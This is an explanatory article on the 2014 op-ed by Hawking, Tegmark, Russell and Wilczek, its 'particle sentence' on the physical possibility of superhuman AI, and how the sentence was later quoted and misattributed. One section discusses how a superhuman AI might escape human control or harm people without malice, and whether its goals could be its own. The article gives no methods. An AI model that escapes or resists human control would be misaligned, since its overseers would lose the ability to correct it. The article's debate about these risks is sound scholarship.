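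Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also believe that minds are physical and that machines will never match them. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they argue that nobody can obtain the mathematical models that a thinking machine would need. To simulate a brain from physical law, a programmer would have to specify the state of about 10²⁶ particles and everything they exchange with their surroundings. AI companies don't work that way, so this does little to show that they will fail. Landgrebe and Smith's more relevant objection is that a program learns reliably from data only if the future resembles that data, and human life keeps producing situations that don't. But people also learn from a limited past and cope with new situations. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no machine could adapt as people do.

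### What does Rutherford's mistake show?

Experts have been wrong about feasibility before. Russell (2014) gave an example from atomic energy in *Of myths and moonshine*, his reply to the argument in Lanier (2014), *The Myth Of AI*, that the mythology around AI does more harm than the technology. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, called hopes of getting power from atoms "the merest moonshine". The next day, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a neutron-driven chain reaction while crossing a road near Russell Square in London. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that the wait for such breakthroughs might last centuries, and Russell replied that it is sometimes a matter of hours.

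Rutherford's case shows that an expert's confident dismissal of a technology is weak evidence against it when physics allows it. He knew as much about the nucleus as anyone alive, but he was missing one idea, and nobody could have predicted when it would come.

Russell's example doesn't show that AI is near, or even that such reversals are common, because he chose it knowing how it ended. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Walsh quotes, lists technologies that were predicted but never arrived, including domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars, all of which are physically possible. AI has also fallen short of predictions. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that thinking machines already existed and would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind. In 1993 Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create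 superhuman intelligence.

Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) half-jokingly applied a rule from the writer Arthur C. Clarke to Russell. The rule is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. Even if the rule is sound, it can't be used to predict when something will happen. The "hours" in Russell's story also cover only the time between Rutherford's dismissal and Szilard's idea. Szilard didn't demonstrate fission in uranium with neutrons until March 1939, five and a half years later.

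### Would it explode or escape control?

Even if people build a superhuman machine, an explosive transition may not follow. The four scientists write only that it is "possible", and their premises don't justify a stronger claim. Good's argument requires each machine to design a better one, without the improvements becoming too small or too slow. The physical limits leave room for many improvements, but they don't determine how hard each one will be.

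Walsh describes how self-improvement might fizzle out. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the machine's original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The gains are then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which never add up to more than 1, so the machine never gets beyond double its original intelligence. If each redesign added 10% instead, fifty of them would multiply its intelligence by 117. (It isn't obvious what that would mean. As Walsh notes, whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale, and nobody has an agreed scale for intelligence.)

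He also distinguishes a system's ability to do a task from its ability to improve itself. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech and images, but researchers, not the networks themselves, had slowly improved the learning algorithms.

Whether people could control the machine depends partly on its goals, which the particle sentence doesn't address. If a kilogram of matter can perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second, it can do so whatever the operations are for. Tegmark, Deutsch and Dennett all think that minds are physical, but they disagree about what to expect from AI, and more physics wouldn't settle their disagreement. Tegmark thinks that a machine could be dangerous without any malice, just as people who build a dam can flood an anthill without having anything against the ants. Deutsch expects artificial minds to choose their own goals and to be about as dangerous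 as humans are, so he recommends giving them rights and a place in society. Dennett describes the AI of 2015 as a "mindless slave" and worries about the people who trust it too much.

### What do AI test scores show?

Much of the evidence for progress in AI comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that developers use to compare their models. One benchmark, SWE-bench, has 2,294 real software problems from open-source projects, and a model solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. The best models scored near 80% on a subset that people had checked.

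In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on that subset, according to Landgrebe and Smith. Its evaluators had examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some reference solutions from memory, so the models had probably seen them in training. Memorised answers make models look better than they are, while broken tests make them look worse.

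A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses code that isn't publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on the older subset. Landgrebe and Smith admit that some of the gap comes from the newer test's longer and harder tasks. They also grant that language models are very effective at programming when people review the output carefully.

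Scores like these are evidence about feasibility, because they measure what developers had managed to build at the time. They can't show whether intelligence has a ceiling, since human programmers had already solved the problems. They are some evidence about an intelligence explosion, because building AI takes a lot of programming, but repairing existing software differs from inventing a better way for machines to learn. A model's score also doesn't indicate what goals the model might pursue.

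## How has the sentence been quoted since?

The particle sentence now often circulates under Hawking's name alone. The Independent, which published the British version, gave the other three scientists less prominence from the day it appeared. It named only Hawking in the headline, credited "a group of leading scientists" underneath, and identified all four in a note at the foot of the page. The American version's web address was also under Hawking's name, although Tegmark says the piece ran on his own Huffington Post blog.

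### Reception in 2014

Other sites followed the headline in focusing on Hawking. *Stephen Hawking is Terrified of Artificial Intelligence*, posted by Alex on the blog Neatorama on 5 May, calls the piece "Hawking's op-ed" and names none of his co-authors. On 11 May, *Stephen Hawking on the risks of AI* (Payne, 2014) reposted the op-ed's opening paragraph on the robotics site Robohub. In Sweden, commenters under Häggström's *Transcendence trailer* (2014) noted that coverage naming Hawking had also appeared in the business daily Dagens Industri and the American satirical paper The Onion. The correct credit was easy to find, since a copy of The Independent's text on the website of the Center for Genetics and Society lists all four authors at the top.

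Some early reports also turned the statement about what physics allows into a forecast. In *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, Rougeau wrote that computers more powerful than the human brain are physically possible and "likely to happen in 'the coming decades'". He took the phrase "the coming decades" from the op-ed's paragraph on recent progress, where the scientists expect future advances to outshine Siri and self-driving cars. They never say that superhuman machines are likely by any date. The Atlantic similarly paraphrased the particle sentence as a warning of a coming "time". The op-ed made this change easy because it had dropped the question about timing that followed the sentence in Tegmark's 2013 text.

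Deepak Chopra, a doctor and popular writer on spirituality and health, answered the Huffington Post version in *Why "Intelligent" Computers Are Dumber Than Your Ten-Year-Old*. He credited all four scientists but dated their article five days too early. He too read it as a forecast, writing that they "tell us that computers are coming dangerously close" to being able to turn on their masters. He said he smiled through most of it because the gap between fiction and reality "seems pretty wide right now". That is a fair comment on the computers of 2014, but the particle sentence is about what physics allows, so its truth doesn't depend on how capable those computers were.

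Readers of the forum LessWrong, many of whom already worried about AI, were more interested in who had signed. One was startled to see Russell's name but gave little weight to the physicists, describing them as "well outside their area of expertise". Another found nothing new in the piece but called it the biggest endorsement the cause had received. A third thought it contained too little argument to persuade anyone who wasn't already concerned. Someone replied that it was an argument from authority, and that six paragraphs for Huffington Post readers could hardly be anything more. When the British version came out, a member started a second thread, *Hawking on AI*, and noted that the text was almost the same.

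The complaint about authority is reasonable for most of the op-ed but less so for the sentence about particles, since three of the four authors were physicists.

### Which lines people quote

Journalists in 2014 mostly quoted the lines about danger. Alex quoted the passage about machines outsmarting financial markets and the line that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". The Independent quoted the line about control again that December and credited it to the whole group. A post on the technology site HackerNoon uses the joke about the alien message and attributes it to "a quartet of prestigious scientists".

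The particle sentence has done better as a quotation for reference. QuoteProject, a website of famous quotations, attributes it to Hawking without a date or source and recommends it for lectures on AI. The site leaves out the clause about "no fundamental limits". The cut improves the sentence, because only the missing clause is false if read literally. But readers there can't tell that Hawking had three co-authors or that the sentence came from an article about risk. The same page also quotes Hawking as regarding the brain as "a computer which will stop working when its components fail", which supplies the premise about brains that the op-ed left out.

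An earlier version of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI printed the sentence nearly word for word, as established fact rather than as an argument. By late 2026 the article presented it as a quotation from Hawking alone, saying that he "argued that superintelligence is physically possible" on this ground. This wrongly leaves out Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, but "physically possible" is more exact than anything in the op-ed itself.

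A second Wikipedia article, on AI takeover, also credits Hawking with the sentence, and with the line that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history. Hawking signed both statements, but the first originated with Tegmark and the second with Russell.

### The BBC remark

In December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about new software in his speech computer that predicted his next words. According to The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, he added that such an AI "would take off on its own" and redesign itself.

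People easily confuse this remark with the op-ed because both date from 2014 and carry Hawking's name. Hawking made the remark alone, in a spoken answer about danger, whereas the particle sentence is a joint written statement about what matter can compute. The Independent distinguished the two in its report of the interview, and described the May article as the work of Hawking "with a group of leading scientists".

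Two months later, Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, used the BBC remark to represent Hawking's 2014 view of AI and paired it with his 2010 warning that an advanced alien civilisation would probably destroy humanity. Livio wrote that, taken seriously, the two statements could even imply that people should neither search for aliens nor try to build better AI. The op-ed does not support that conclusion, since it describes the potential benefits of AI as "huge" and includes a call for more research on how to get them safely.

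### Hawking's speech and book

Hawking returned to the argument on 19 October 2016, when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* describes it as a £10 million centre run with Oxford, Berkeley and Imperial College London. In the transcript, *LCFI Launch*, Hawking (2016) recalls that "in 2014, I and a few others called for more research", and jokes that he is glad someone was listening. He also reuses several sentences from the op-ed with small changes. For example, he says that success in creating AI "could be" the biggest event in the history of civilisation, where the op-ed had said it "would be" the biggest event in human history.

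In the speech, Hawking drops the particles and says instead that there is "no deep difference" between what a biological brain can achieve and what a computer can achieve. He concludes that computers can in theory "emulate human intelligence — and exceed it". This supports emulating human intelligence but not exceeding it, because if brains and computers can achieve the same things, that is no reason to expect either to do better. Hawking also needed the point that human brains are nowhere near the limit, which the sentence about particles had supplied. An advantage of the speech is that it states openly that brains and computers are comparable, so someone like Penrose can see at once where to disagree.

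Hawking (2018) repeats the original sentence word for word in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published seven months after his death, in a chapter titled "Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?". Much of the rest of the op-ed also appears there, with some changes.

| The Independent, 2014 | Hawking, 2018 |
|---|---|
| "No fundamental limits", then a colon and the particle sentence | The same words, as two separate sentences |
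| AI may bring "great wealth and great dislocation" | AI may bring "great prosperity and equality" |
| Machines might develop weapons "we cannot even understand" | Machines might subdue people with such weapons |
| Dismissing intelligent machines may be the "worst mistake in history" | It may be the "worst mistake ever" |
| The aliens send "a message" | They send "a text message" |
| Four non-profit institutes, all named | "A few small non-profit institutes", none named |

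The "text message", the "worst mistake ever" and the "small" institutes all match the Huffington Post version, so whoever assembled the chapter probably worked from that text or a draft of it. The book doesn't explain the change from dislocation to equality, which turns a warning into a promise. Replacing the colon with a full stop matters more for the argument, because the colon in the op-ed presented the particle sentence as the reason for believing in "no fundamental limits". The book doesn't connect the two claims, which makes the second easier to quote without the first.

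The chapter is in the first person and doesn't mention Tegmark, Russell or Wilczek. Hawking writes that Bill Gates, Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk "have echoed my concerns", and a reader would assume that the wording was his as well. He may not be to blame for the omission. According to a publisher's note, the book draws on his personal archive of speeches, interviews and essays, and colleagues, family and his estate helped to complete it after he died.

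The physicist Kip Thorne warns in his introduction to the book that Hawking's answers to four of the ten questions, including the one about AI, "cannot possibly be rooted solidly in his science". That is right for most of the chapter, but the sentence about particles is closer to Hawking's own subject than the forecasts around it are.

The book also contains a longer argument that superhuman AI is possible. Hawking sees no significant difference between how an earthworm's brain works and how a computer computes. He believes evolution implies that a human brain can't be qualitatively different from a worm's, and he concludes that computers can in principle match human intelligence "or even better it". The first step assumes that brains compute, which is the point in dispute, though fewer readers will object to assuming this about worms. The second step is shaky because many small changes can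 add up to a difference in kind, as when water warms gradually and then boils.

Hawking argues that intelligence can exceed its source, since humans became smarter than their ape-like ancestors and "Einstein was smarter than his parents". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks people could never make something smarter than themselves, but it can't show that anything could be smarter than every human, because Einstein was himself human.

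Unlike the op-ed, the book gives a timescale, though the particle sentence doesn't depend on it. Hawking thinks computers are likely to overtake humans within a hundred years if they keep doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, a pattern known as Moore's law. Two chapters earlier, he says that this growth can't continue indefinitely and has already begun to slow, though he expects rapid improvement to last until computers are about as complex as the human brain.

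### Tegmark's shorter version

Tegmark kept using the argument in interviews, in simpler words. In a remark to The Guardian that MIT News reproduces, he calls intelligence "simply a kind of information processing formed by elementary particles moving around" and says that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Why AI Will Help Humanity Flourish* quotes nearly the same words from another interview, where he adds that the machines could be more intelligent "in all ways".

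This version includes the premise about minds that the op-ed left out. But it also defines intelligence as a matter of computing, which Penrose and Searle dispute. Like Tegmark's 2015 wording, it is about what "we" can build, so a listener could easily take it as a claim about engineering.

### Did the op-ed start the public debate?

Tegmark claims in *Life 3.0* that the op-ed helped to start the public debate about AI. The order of events is consistent with this. Within a few weeks, technology sites, a Swedish newspaper and The Onion had picked up the story, and Chopra had written a rebuttal. In January 2015 Hawking, Musk and more than 150 others signed an open letter calling for research on AI's effects on society. That letter is weak evidence for the op-ed's influence, however, because Tegmark's Future of Life Institute drafted it and circulated it at its own conference, and might have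 gathered the same signatures without the op-ed.

The British version also appears to have drawn more attention than the American one. The Atlantic reported that the Huffington Post article had drawn little, despite being at the top of the site's front page. TechRadar, Neatorama and Robohub all followed The Independent's version, whose headline named Hawking. Both versions made the same argument, so his name in the headline probably explains much of the difference.

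The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argued that superhuman AI could threaten human survival, and Hawking's BBC interview also drew attention to AI that year. The Conversation wrote that the interview had "revived the debate", which implies an earlier debate. The op-ed very likely contributed to that earlier debate, but nobody has separated its effect from that of Bostrom's book or Hawking's fame. The sentence about particles probably contributed little, since reports that spring mostly quoted the lines about losing control.
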